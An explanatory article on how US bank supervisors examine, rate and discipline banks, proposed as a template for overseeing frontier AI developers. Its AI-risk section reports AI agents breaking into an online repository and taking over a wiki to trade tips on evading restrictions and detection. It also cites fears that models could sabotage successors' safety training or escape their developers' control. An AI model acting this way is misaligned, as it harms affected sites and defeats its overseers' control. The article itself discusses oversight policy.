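# Bank supervision as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

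## What bank supervision is and why it is proposed for AI developers

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials who can demand private information from a bank and use their own judgement in acting on what they find. The public agency that does this is called the supervisor, and its employees who inspect banks are called examiners. Perkins (2020) points out in *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*, a report for the US Congress, that federal examiners regularly check whether banks are well managed and safely profitable, but do not do this for companies in most other American industries. Since 2025, several scholars and, more recently, the head of an AI company have proposed similar supervision for frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general AI models.

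### Rules, supervision and enforcement

The word "regulation" often covers everything a government does to keep banks in order, but writing rules, supervising and punishing breaches are separate jobs.

Rule-writing sets requirements in advance for every bank of a given kind. The main example is the capital requirement, which makes a bank fund at least a set share of its assets with its owners' money, so that losses fall on the owners before the depositors. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo dates the first binding US capital requirement to 1985, before which the agencies had only guidelines. The agencies' rules now fill half a dozen volumes of the federal code.

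Bank supervisors examine individual banks and judge how well the managers handle risk, but leave them to run the bank. For example, a bank might meet its capital requirement but lend heavily to office developers in a single city, with nobody senior keeping track of the total. Even if no rule forbids this, an examiner who reads the loan files can tell the managers to set a limit on such lending and check later whether they did. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* justifies this discretion on the ground that no set of rules can anticipate every risk.

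Enforcement is the formal legal response to misconduct. For example, US rules restrict a bank's lending to its insiders, and a bank that breaks them may have to pay a fine.

In practice, regulation, supervision and enforcement overlap. An archived Federal Reserve page, *Supervision & Regulation*, lists "unsafe or unsound practices" alongside breaches of law as grounds for formal action, so an agency can penalise conduct that no specific rule names. Supervision also gets much of its force from the threat of enforcement. Most of what examiners tell a bank is not legally binding, Tarullo writes, but banks usually act on it because ignoring it could lead to a formal order or a refused merger. The Federal Reserve likens examiners to referees, who watch the play and issue warnings. The comparison slightly understates the job, because examiners, unlike referees, can object to reckless conduct that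 the rules allow.

### Why governments supervise banks

A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at short notice and lends the money out for years. Suppose a bank has $10 in cash and $90 in sound loans. It owes its depositors $92, and the remaining $8 is its owners' stake. A rumour spreads, and depositors ask for $30 back. The bank pays the first $10 in cash and must sell loans quickly to raise the other $20. If buyers offer only 70 cents on the dollar, it has to sell about $28.60 of loans, losing about $8.60. That is more than the owners' whole stake, so the bank is now insolvent, even though all its borrowers were paying on time. Depositors who expect this have good reason to withdraw their money first, so even a false rumour can make a bank fail.

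Trouble at one bank also spreads to others, and Tarullo describes several ways this happens. A bank that cannot repay its debts may ruin the firms that lent to it. Depositors may pull their money from banks that resemble the one in trouble, as they did at Signature Bank and First Republic when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in the spring of 2023. When a failing bank sells assets in a hurry, their price falls, which lowers the recorded value of similar assets at other firms. The first bank's shareholders don't pay for any of that damage, so they have no reason to consider it when they decide how much risk to take. If enough banks weaken at once, even creditworthy households and businesses cannot borrow, and a recession gets deeper or longer.

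Governments have responded with a safety net. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, lends to banks that run short of cash. Either might have saved the bank in the example, because insured depositors would have had no reason to run and a loan from the central bank would have spared it the hurried sale. But the safety net also creates what economists call moral hazard. Insured depositors have little reason to care what their bank does with their money, so a reckless bank can attract deposits about as easily as a careful one. If a bank is so large that people expect the government to rescue it, its other creditors worry less too. The public now carries risk that depositors used to carry, and examiners do some of the checking that depositors no longer do.

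Tarullo argues that rules could not do this work alone because nobody can observe a bank's chance of failing. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a factory chimney and hold the factory to a limit, but a rule that allowed each bank a 1 per cent risk of failure would be impossible to check. Regulators therefore set rules for stand-ins they can observe, chiefly capital and liquidity (cash, and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash). These stand-ins miss some risks. A balance sheet shows an outsider how much a bank holds in commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank vetted them or what has happened to the buildings since. Banks can also grow a risky line of business very fast. Examiners with access to internal records are supposed to catch what the stand-ins miss.

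How much risk bank examiners should tolerate is unsettled. They have to tolerate some, because a bank that took no risk would hold only government debt and lend to nobody, but Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. Tarullo suggests that supervisors should protect the balance between lending and safety that the written rules already strike, and step in when a bank's conduct undermines it. Neither Congress nor the agencies have adopted his proposal as a standard.

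### Who supervises which banks

In the United States, a bank's main federal supervisor depends on whether its charter, the licence that allows it to operate, comes from the federal government or a state. For a state bank, it also depends on whether the bank has chosen to join the Federal Reserve System. Perkins counts the banks in each group as of October 2020.

| Main federal supervisor | Banks it supervises for soundness | Number, October 2020 |
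|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks, which hold a federal charter | 1,060 |
| Federal Reserve | State banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System | 736 |
| FDIC | State banks that do not belong to it | 3,242 |

State agencies also supervise state banks, alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. They therefore help oversee about 79 per cent of US banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, and counts from 2020 give the same share. That share doesn't reflect the banks' size, however. The main banks of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup all hold national charters, so they are supervised by the OCC, an agency that dates back to a law of 1863. The Federal Reserve supervises every parent company that owns a bank, whichever agency supervises the bank. At JPMorgan Chase, the OCC supervises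 the main bank and the Federal Reserve supervises the parent. If a group's only bank is a state member of the Federal Reserve System, the Federal Reserve supervises both the bank and its parent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau generally checks how banks with more than $10 billion in assets treat their customers.

With so many agencies supervising banks, standards might differ, and banks might seek out the most lenient agency. Congress created a joint council in 1978 to keep examinations uniform. Supervision depends on a bank's size as well as its charter. The Cleveland Fed's *Federal Reserve 101* (2025) sets the threshold for a "large" bank at $100 billion in assets, and the proposals for AI are modeled on the supervision of these large banks.

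In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, supervises banks for soundness. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, and national authorities supervise most of the others.

### Frontier AI developers and the harms feared from their models

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and carry out tasks in many fields. Which companies qualify can change as models improve. Peter Wills's paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, counts three to six US companies at the level where it considers catastrophic risks present, fewer than the eight US bank holding companies it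 counts under the Federal Reserve's fullest form of supervision. The essay says the number of AI companies may grow because capabilities have tended to become cheaper to reproduce.

One fear is that people will use the models to do damage. Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public after internal tests showed that it could find hidden software flaws faster and in greater numbers than any existing tool or human effort. On 7 April 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the chief executives of five major banks to brief them on the model, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Others worry that the models could help with weapons, especially biological ones.

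Another fear is that models will act against the wishes of the people who run them, and some already have. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) describes two cases at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of open-source AI software. Researchers later found that OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection.

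Forecasts go much further than these incidents. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents (agents whose aims differ from those of their makers) could seize much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The warning appears in ifeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. These are personal estimates, and no recorded incident comes near them in scale. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, told CNBC that his team had not seen the catastrophic results people expect from models that combine stealth with unprecedented ability. In *The Case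 for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills also calls many of the gravest risks speculative for now, and treats that as a reason to watch the companies closely before writing rigid rules for them.

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them to the public. The LessWrong essay predicts that the most serious future risks will arise from this internal use, especially when models help to build their successors. A model might sabotage its successor's safety training or escape the company's control, or a thief might copy it. Tests timed to a product launch would come too late to prevent these harms. The essay's case for supervision relies heavily on this timing problem. A bank can also go from healthy to failing between two scheduled inspections, and large banks have supervisors who watch them all year round.

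### How the comparison entered the AI debate

The comparison took shape in legal scholarship in 2025, when Wills drew on bank supervision to argue for supervising AI developers. That July, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Bank supervision likewise focuses on the firm. The idea reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Amodei promised independent evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic and cited bank supervision as a precedent in an essay. Within two weeks Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, endorsed the parallel in the Financial Times, arguing that banking and AI both change quickly and affect the whole economy. In the Arabic version of the article, *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need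 close supervision"), Hughes (2026) called for a new public agency with its own examiners.

Amodei and Hughes both cite bank supervision as a precedent, but for different arrangements. Anthropic is voluntarily admitting private evaluators, while Hughes wants government officials who can order a company to fix the problems they find. How closely either plan resembles bank supervision depends on what examiners can see inside the firm, what they can compel it to do, who pays for them, and who controls the supervisor, including who can dismiss its head.

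## What examiners do inside a large bank

A team of examiners works all year on each of the largest American banks. The most detailed public account of such teams comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks that carry out the Federal Reserve's supervision. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) draws on 2014 interviews with the New York Fed's supervisors and on internal records of how they spent their hours. All six authors worked at the New York Fed, and they set out to describe the work rather than judge whether it succeeds.

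At the end of 2014, the New York Fed's supervision group had about 675 people. Each of the largest firms had its own team of 9 to 21 examiners, with an average of 13. A senior officer led the team and dealt with the bank's chief executive and board. Under that officer, some examiners followed the bank's finances, others its main lines of business, and others its governance, including how it paid its staff. Each firm also had an average of about nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, so a typical team had about 22 people in total. Smaller firms got much less attention, with 32 supervisors covering about 25 foreign banks.

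These figures exclude the OCC's examiners at national banks owned by the same groups. The law requires the Federal Reserve to rely on those examiners' reports as far as possible.

### The supervisory year

At the start of each year, the team identifies the main risks facing the bank and plans which to study closely. The staff usually can't examine everything, so the plan has to leave things out, and it keeps some time free for surprises. For the largest firms, a committee of senior Federal Reserve officials sets the final priorities and reviews the plan with the team twice a year. The team does not show the plan to the bank.

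Much of the work that follows is "continuous monitoring", which means reading the bank's reports and talking to its managers. The reports arrive daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. Some follow a standard form so that examiners can compare banks. Others are the bank's own management reports, with whatever measures its executives use. Examiners are particularly interested in papers written for the board, because these show what the directors knew when they made a decision.

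The team may ask for any report or data the bank produces and has access to the bank's internal reporting systems. But nobody on a team of 22 can read everything a large bank sends, so examiners mostly look for changes since the last report. They also depend on the bank's staff to compile the figures, so if the bank measures a risk badly, its reports can mislead the examiners as well as its own managers.

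Examiners also use meetings to learn what isn't in the reports. The head of the team meets the chief executive and board members, the financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and other examiners meet the managers who run each business. Some meetings have a set agenda, while others let managers raise whatever they think is important. Examiners ask what the bank decided and how it reached the decision. A stock question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, because conflicting answers can reveal an unreported problem.

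When something needs a closer look, the team can open a targeted examination. It writes to the bank to announce the examination and request information, and sets out in a memo which questions it will answer and how. Examiners then interview staff, read files and test a sample of transactions. They present their conclusions at a closing meeting and send the bank a formal report. Senior colleagues review each stage, which makes examinations slow. Teams therefore often prefer a less formal review, which can involve the same interviews and tests but starts sooner.

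In a horizontal examination, examiners ask the same question at several banks at once. This lets them see whether one bank's practice is unusual, which is hard to tell from inside that bank. It also helps them treat banks alike. Since 1977, for example, the federal agencies have jointly reviewed large loans shared among several lenders. In 2015 the review covered loans of at least $20 million shared by three or more supervised institutions. Without it, examiners at one bank might call a loan sound while examiners at another called the same loan doubtful.

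The time records give a rough idea of the balance between these activities. In 2014, work on the largest firms took up the equivalent of 189 full-time staff in New York:

| Activity | Full-time equivalents, 2014 |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring and all other work, including some that was not supervision | 113 |
| Horizontal programmes and examinations | 30 |
| Examinations of a single firm | 25 |
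| Less formal in-depth reviews | 21 |

Employees classified their own hours, so the boundaries between categories are imprecise. Eisenbach and colleagues write that about half of the teams' work involved more than one firm, a much higher share than the table suggests. Some of the ordinary monitoring may also have served cross-firm projects.

At the end of the year, the team uses what it has learned to propose scores for the bank and writes down its reasons. The committee then considers the largest firms together, so that one team is not much stricter than another. In 2014 the scores ran from 1 (the best) to 5 and covered risk management and financial condition, among other things. The Federal Reserve has since given large firms separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The bank's managers and directors learn from the rating what the supervisor thinks of them, and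 a poor rating can restrict the bank's growth.

### Why examiners mostly judge the bank's controls

Examiners spend much of their effort assessing whether a large bank can find, measure and limit its own risks. They do not approve each loan or trade, because the bank makes too many and the Federal Reserve's policy is that managing risk is the bank's job. For property loans, they might ask who sets the lending limit, whether that person has reliable figures, and what happens when a branch exceeds the limit. They then test some loans to see whether the bank follows its procedure.

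They also make their own assessment of the bank's capital and liquidity, since a bank with good procedures can still be short of cash. The balance between the two kinds of work is in dispute. Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, wants examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedural faults, according to Wallstreetcn's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. But in a 2026 speech quoted in *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*, she called strong risk management "essential" and said that examiners would continue to issue findings on it where appropriate.

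The distinction is hard to apply because the importance of a weak control depends on the loss it might allow, and often nobody can tell how large that loss would be until it happens.

### An invented example: from a weekly report to a written finding

Suppose an examiner is reading a large bank's weekly liquidity report. The bank has $20 billion in cash and assets it can sell quickly. In its plan for a bad month, the bank assumes customers will withdraw $14 billion, so it seems to have $6 billion to spare.

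The examiner notices that deposits from investment funds have grown from $12 billion to $30 billion in nine months. In its plan, the bank still assumes that the funds would withdraw only 10 per cent of this, or $3 billion, in a bad month. It expects other customers to withdraw another $11 billion. If the funds withdrew half their money instead, total withdrawals would reach $26 billion, and the bank would be $6 billion short.

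At this point the examiner has no proof of a weakness. The bank's treasurer says the funds use these accounts for daily payments and don't want to move them. But the manager who brought in the funds says they came because the bank offered a higher interest rate than its rivals, which suggests they would leave for a better one.

The team asks for account records, which show that three of the funds withdrew $4 billion within two days in the spring, more than the plan expects all the funds to withdraw in a month. Liquidity specialists at the supervisor compare the assumption with those of similar banks and find it unusually optimistic. The team then opens a targeted examination of how the bank chose the 10 per cent figure. The examiners learn that the treasury set it three years earlier, when the funds were minor customers, and that nobody outside the treasury has checked it since.

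The examiners present their conclusion at the closing meeting, and the bank can correct any factual mistakes. After their superiors review the conclusion, the examiners send the board a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that tells a bank to correct a weakness. This one gives the bank six months to base its withdrawal assumptions on evidence and to have someone independent of the treasury review them regularly, but it doesn't tell the bank which customers to accept.

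The bank writes a plan to fix the weakness, and the examiners check that the bank carries it out. They close the matter only when they believe the new procedure will last. The matters requiring attention that the New York Fed issued to its largest firms from 2011 and had closed by November 2014 stayed open for an average of 1.4 years. In the invented case, the weakness would also affect the bank's next liquidity rating and probably the following year's plan.

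### Residence and continuous attention

Amodei's promise to give evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic resembles the best-known image of bank supervision, an examiner with a desk at the bank. The OCC has tended to station examiners in the offices of the largest banks. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices and visit when they need to. In the euro area, staff from the European Central Bank and the national supervisors form a joint team for each of the largest banks. That team monitors the bank throughout the year, while separate inspection teams do most of the longer on-site work.

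All these supervisors give large banks continuous attention, whether or not their staff work on site. At the New York Fed, for example, teams spent around 90 per cent of their hours at the banks for about ten years before 2014, usually in a separate area that only team members could enter. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 55 per cent, and the New York Fed was moving the teams permanently back to its own offices. Examiners could by then reach the banks' systems remotely, and their managers wanted them to share more information with colleagues and be more independent of the banks they examined.

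Over the same period, examiners spent less time in banks' buildings but got to know individual banks better, because the New York Fed had more of its risk specialists concentrate on a single firm. Before a reorganisation in 2011, these specialists moved from bank to bank as projects required, and fewer than 5 per cent of the risk staff spent at least two-thirds of their time on one firm. Afterwards the share rose above 30 per cent.

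Examiners may spend a few weeks at a small bank and then not carry out another full examination for a year or more, whereas they supervise large banks continuously. In September 2026 the federal agencies raised the asset limit for banks to qualify for an 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Fed restructures bank supervision after Silicon Valley Bank review*.

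Working on the premises still has advantages. Examiners can more easily take a small question to a manager, and they may pick up things that nobody would put in a report. But they are also more likely to start seeing matters as the bank does, which is one reason the Federal Reserve limits how long they stay with one firm.

### Stress tests

Monitoring and examinations mostly assess a bank as it is now. A stress test estimates whether the bank would withstand a specified severe event. The Federal Reserve (2025) says its annual test is meant to ensure that large banks have enough capital to keep lending in a severe recession.

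The Federal Reserve's board in Washington sets the scenario, including how far unemployment rises and how far house and share prices fall. Banks supply detailed data on their loans and other assets, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses, income and remaining capital as the imaginary recession unfolds. For banks with large trading businesses, the scenario also includes a sudden shock to financial markets. Large banks run their own tests too, but the Federal Reserve does not simply accept the results.

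The test result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold in ordinary times. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12 per cent of its assets, adjusted for risk, and the models show it falling to 9 per cent at the worst point. With some adjustments, that fall of 3 percentage points becomes the bank's "stress capital buffer", which it must hold on top of the minimum requirement.

The test used to involve more judgement about managers. In the version Eisenbach and colleagues describe, which covered 31 firms, the Federal Reserve also examined how each bank planned its capital. If it objected to a bank's plan, it could restrict that bank's dividends and share buybacks.

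For years the Federal Reserve published the scenarios when the test began but kept important details of its models private. Banks complained that they could not tell why their requirements changed from year to year. In October 2025 the board proposed to open both the scenarios and the models to public comment. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* describes the plan to publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions. Bowman complained that the board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

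Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency* sets out the proposed timetable, under which the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments and settle the final version by 15 February. The Federal Reserve followed much the same procedure for the 2026 test and put the final scenarios, the supporting models and its replies to comments on its website. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, it also decided to leave banks' existing buffers in place through 2027 so that it could use public comments on the models before calculating new buffers.

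The board made the change permanent on 30 September 2026. The final rule requires the board to publish details of the models and scenarios for comment every year, EconoTimes reports. Each bank's confidential data remains secret. The rule also averages each bank's results from the two latest tests.

Openness lets outsiders find mistakes in the models and lets banks plan for their requirements. But a bank that knows the equations can also work out which assets the test treats leniently and buy more of them, which would improve its result without necessarily making it safer. The board approved the final rule by six votes to one, and the dissenting member warned that the changes would weaken banks' resilience, according to a Wallstreetcn headline.

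### Confidentiality

Most of what a supervisor learns about an individual bank stays secret. Most formal enforcement orders are public, but the supervisor does not normally publish matters requiring attention, and the bank is not allowed to publish its rating. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, explains that the public knows little about supervision because examiners rely heavily on banks' confidential information and many of the examiners' actions are also confidential.

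There are good reasons for the secrecy. Bank files contain customers' private affairs and business plans that would interest competitors. Managers may also be more willing to discuss a weakness if they don't expect it to become public. Publishing the weakness could also do damage. If the fictional bank's depositors learned that it might run $6 billion short, many would withdraw their money at once, and the examiners' warning could cause the shortage they wanted to prevent.

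Outsiders can rarely tell whether examiners are doing a good job. Tarullo points out that supervision is hard to monitor for much the same reason that banks are: the important information is out of sight. Congress and the public often learn what examiners knew only after a bank has failed. Even senior officials within an agency struggle to judge how well the examiners below them use their discretion.

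### The Federal Reserve's staff cuts and reorganisation

The Federal Reserve has begun to change who does this work and who is responsible for it. In October 2025 Bowman announced that its supervision and regulation division would shrink from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through departures and retirements. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) took the figures from a memo to staff. They exclude examiners employed by the Reserve Banks, and New York alone had more than 500 supervisory staff in 2014. PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* reported that another memo, in June 2026, reorganised the division but did not mention further job cuts.

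On 6 October 2026 Bowman announced a larger change. Until then, the board in Washington had set supervisory policy while the twelve Reserve Banks examined the banks in their districts. The new plan groups this work into five regions that follow state lines, each with one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Reserve Bank employees will still conduct the examinations, but the Reserve Bank presidents will no longer oversee them in the same way.

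The reason was an independent review Bowman had commissioned into the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. According to EconoTimes, the review found that supervisors took a good deal of action but did not reduce the bank's main vulnerabilities, and it blamed the division of responsibility and authority between the board and the Reserve Banks. Bowman also blamed the Federal Reserve's many committees, which she said delayed decisions and let individuals avoid responsibility for them. She plans to use fewer committees.

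In the yearly cycle, committees compare ratings across banks and stop one team from being much harsher than another. A single regional leader could act faster and would find it harder to blame others, but might also repeat the same mistake at every bank in the region.

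## What a supervisor can force a bank to do

If the bank in the invented example ignored the finding about its deposits, its supervisor could take increasingly severe measures and eventually close it. The supervisor wouldn't have to try each measure in turn. The mildest measures are private and depend mostly on examiners' judgement. The severe ones need legal grounds and usually a hearing. Congress set out most of those grounds in section 1818 of title 12 of the U.S. Code.

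The intermediate powers are fairly recent. For decades after 1863, Tarullo writes, the OCC's main legal remedy against a national bank that broke the law was to close it, which was often too drastic to use. In 1966, Congress gave the agencies power to remove bank officials and to order banks to stop dangerous practices. It added the power to impose fines in 1978.

### Advice, written findings and ratings

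The mildest measure is informal advice. An examiner points out a weakness, and the bank decides what to do about it.

A matter requiring attention is more serious because the agency expects the bank to act on it, but the finding alone is not enforceable in court. The OCC and the FDIC confirm in the Federal Register (2026) that failing to correct such a matter is not, on its own, an "unsafe or unsound practice", the main legal ground for an order. They base their authority to issue these findings on their general power to inspect banks. The OCC's instructions to examiners already described such findings in 1951.

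The supervisor can also lower the bank's CAMELS rating. Examiners score the bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give it an overall score. Since 1996, examiners have had instructions to give management "special consideration" in the overall score, which is not a simple average. CAMELS scores apply to the bank rather than its parent company.

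A bank with a poor overall or management score can lose its "well managed" status, and with it the freedom to expand in certain ways without asking permission. In a separate Federal Register (2026) notice, the joint council of bank agencies cites a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues that found lending grew much more slowly at downgraded banks. The study controlled for some other causes, but examiners tend to downgrade banks that are already in trouble, so the rating may not explain the whole difference.

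Examiners' scores are confidential, but a low one can also lead to a formal order. If a bank has a less than satisfactory score for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity and does not correct the problem, its supervisor may treat that as an unsafe or unsound practice, which is a ground for such an order.

### Agreements, orders and fines

In a written agreement, a bank promises its supervisor that it will make specific corrections. If the bank breaks the agreement, the supervisor can seek an order or a fine for the breach, without proving that the original practice was dangerous.

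A cease-and-desist order is compulsory. The agency can seek one if it concludes that the bank has engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, or has broken a law, a written agreement or a written condition of an earlier approval. It can also act if it has reasonable cause to believe that the bank is about to do so. The agency serves a notice that states the facts, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. The agency both brings the charges and makes the final decision. If it finds the charges proved, it can order the bank to stop the practice and repair the damage. For example, it can make the bank sell loans, hire qualified managers, give up a line of business or stop growing. The order takes effect after 30 days. A bank can instead consent to an order, avoiding the hearing but giving up its right to appeal.

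The agency can issue a temporary order before the hearing is over if the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent, use up much of its assets or earnings, weaken its condition or harm its depositors in the meantime. The order takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to suspend it.

The agency can also fine banks and individuals for each day that misconduct continues. These are the maximum amounts in the statute, before adjustment for inflation:

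| What the agency must show | Maximum fine per day |
|---|---|
| A breach of a law, an order, a written condition or a written agreement | $5,000 |
| Such a breach, a reckless unsafe or unsound practice, or a breach of fiduciary duty, which also formed part of a pattern, was likely to cause more than a minimal loss, or benefited the offender | $25,000 |
| A knowing breach or unsafe practice that knowingly or recklessly caused a substantial loss to the bank or a substantial gain to the offender | $1 million, or 1 per cent of a bank's assets if that is less |

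Even the highest daily fine is small for a very large bank. For one violation lasting a year, a bank with $1.95 trillion in assets would pay at most $365 million, or about 0.02 per cent of its assets.

### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

Wells Fargo was about that size when the Federal Reserve stopped it from growing. Its employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the bank had already settled with the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in September 2016. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order, with the company's consent, that barred it from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017. The OCC supervises the main bank, but the Federal Reserve could act because section 1818 also covers parent companies.

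MinterEllison's *Wells Fargo to halt growth over governance issues* quotes the Federal Reserve's explanation that the company had pursued growth without managing all its main risks, so serious breaches had not reached the board as they should have. Wells Fargo could keep its existing businesses and continue accepting deposits. To get the limit on its growth lifted, it had to improve its governance and risk management and have a third party review the improvements. The Federal Reserve made every current director sign the order, according to Reg Report's *Wells Fargo ordered by Fed to stop growth* (2018).

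Wells Fargo also agreed to replace three directors by April 2018 and a fourth by the end of the year. Paul Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* points out that the order itself didn't require this. The Federal Reserve was therefore able to announce a change of directors without having to prove a case for removing anyone. It also published letters reprimanding two former board leaders, one of whom had been chief executive as well.

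The Federal Reserve's board voted unanimously to lift the limit on Wells Fargo's growth on 3 June 2025, Schroeder and Anand reported for Reuters. Board member Michael Barr credited the repairs to the company's managers, its directors and strict supervision, in a statement quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The board ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review.

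A growth limit gives managers a continuing reason to fix the problem, because the bank loses more business the longer they take. But the repairs at Wells Fargo took more than seven years. The bank was also dealing with other regulators and changing its leadership during that time, so we can't tell from this case how much the limit achieved on its own.

### Removing a bank's managers

A supervisor can remove a bank's directors, officers and employees and ban them from the industry. This is separate from a president's power to dismiss the head of the supervisor. Under the main removal provision, the agency must prove three things about the person:

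1. **Misconduct.** The person broke a law, a final cease-and-desist order, a written condition or a written agreement, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty (a duty to act in the bank's interests).
2. **Harm or gain.** Because of the misconduct, the bank suffered or will probably suffer financial loss or other damage, depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person benefited.
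3. **Blame.** The misconduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

In the invented example, the supervisor probably could not remove the treasurer for leaving the 10 per cent assumption unchecked for three years. The lapse was careless and could have hurt depositors, but carelessness alone is neither dishonesty nor wilful disregard. The supervisor would have a much stronger case if the treasurer then ignored the written finding for two years and hid new withdrawals from the examiners.

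The agency gives the person written notice of the alleged facts and normally sets a hearing for 30 to 60 days later. After the hearing, the agency decides whether it has proved its case. A removal order takes effect 30 days after the person receives it. If the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, the agency can suspend the person while the case continues. The person then has ten days to ask a federal district court to lift the suspension.

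The person has 30 days to appeal a final order to a federal court of appeals, unless he or she consented to the order. An appeal does not suspend the order unless the court says so. The court can confirm, change or cancel the order.

Someone removed from one bank may not work at any other insured bank or credit union, or at a banking agency, without written consent from both the agency that issued the order and the new employer's regulator. Knowingly breaking the ban is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The agency can begin removal proceedings up to six years after a person leaves, so resigning doesn't prevent them.

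Some offences have separate rules for removal. For example, an agency can seek to remove someone for deliberately breaching certain anti-money-laundering laws without also proving harm to the bank. If a court convicts the person of money laundering, the agency must order removal once no further appeal is possible.

### Ending deposit insurance and closing the bank

The FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance if the bank engages in unsafe or unsound practices, is in too unsafe a condition to continue, or has broken a law, an order or a written agreement. It must first tell the bank's main supervisor, normally at least 30 days before it notifies the bank, so that the supervisor can try to get the problem corrected. The bank then has at least 30 days to prepare for a hearing. The FDIC's board must make the final decision itself. Existing deposits, less any withdrawals, stay insured for six months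 to two years, but new deposits are not insured.

A national bank that loses its insurance must close, and the OCC must appoint the FDIC as receiver to take control of the bank and settle its affairs. A state bank that loses its insurance also loses any membership in the Federal Reserve System. The authority that granted a bank's charter can also close the bank, ending its right to operate. This usually happens because the bank has run out of capital or cash, rather than as a punishment for bad management.

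### Why banks usually obey informal requests

Supervisors seldom have to use their strongest powers, partly because banks regularly need their permission, even to open a branch. If the bank in the invented example hoped to buy a rival next year, an unresolved finding about its liquidity could delay or prevent the purchase. Fixing the weakness might cost the bank much less than losing the deal.

Refusing a request is also risky for a bank, even when the request has no legal force, because the examiners who made it will help decide the bank's next rating. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes that banks generally can't challenge these ratings in public.

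Complying can be expensive too. The OCC notes that some banks respond to findings by hiring consultants, who can charge up to $1,200 an hour at the leading firms. It expects its 2026 rule to save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year by reducing the number of findings.

### The dispute over examiners' discretion

Banks and their supporters object that examiners can use this leverage to impose what are effectively new rules without going through the formal process. An agency that wants every bank to hold more cash normally has to publish a draft regulation and consider public comments. If its examiners instead tell one bank after another to hold more cash, most banks will comply, and the public may never hear about it. One commenter on the 2026 rule complained that the heavy use of matters requiring attention had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision.

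The law's vagueness strengthens the objection. Congress allowed agencies to act against unsafe or unsound practices but never defined them. Many courts have used a description that John Horne, then head of the agency overseeing savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966: conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and might expose an institution to abnormal risk or loss. In *Groos National Bank v. OCC* (1978), a federal appeals court held that Congress had deliberately left the "progressive definition and eradication of such practices" to expert agencies. In 1981 the same court limited that discretion by rejecting an agency's argument that a possible loss of public confidence was enough to make a practice unsafe or unsound, because that would permit "open-ended supervision".

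Defenders of discretion reply, as the Federal Reserve does, that rules can't anticipate every risk. One opponent of the 2026 rule said the 2008 financial crisis had shown this, because regulations had not kept up with what banks were doing. An examiner can respond as soon as a bank starts something dangerous, whereas a new regulation may take years.

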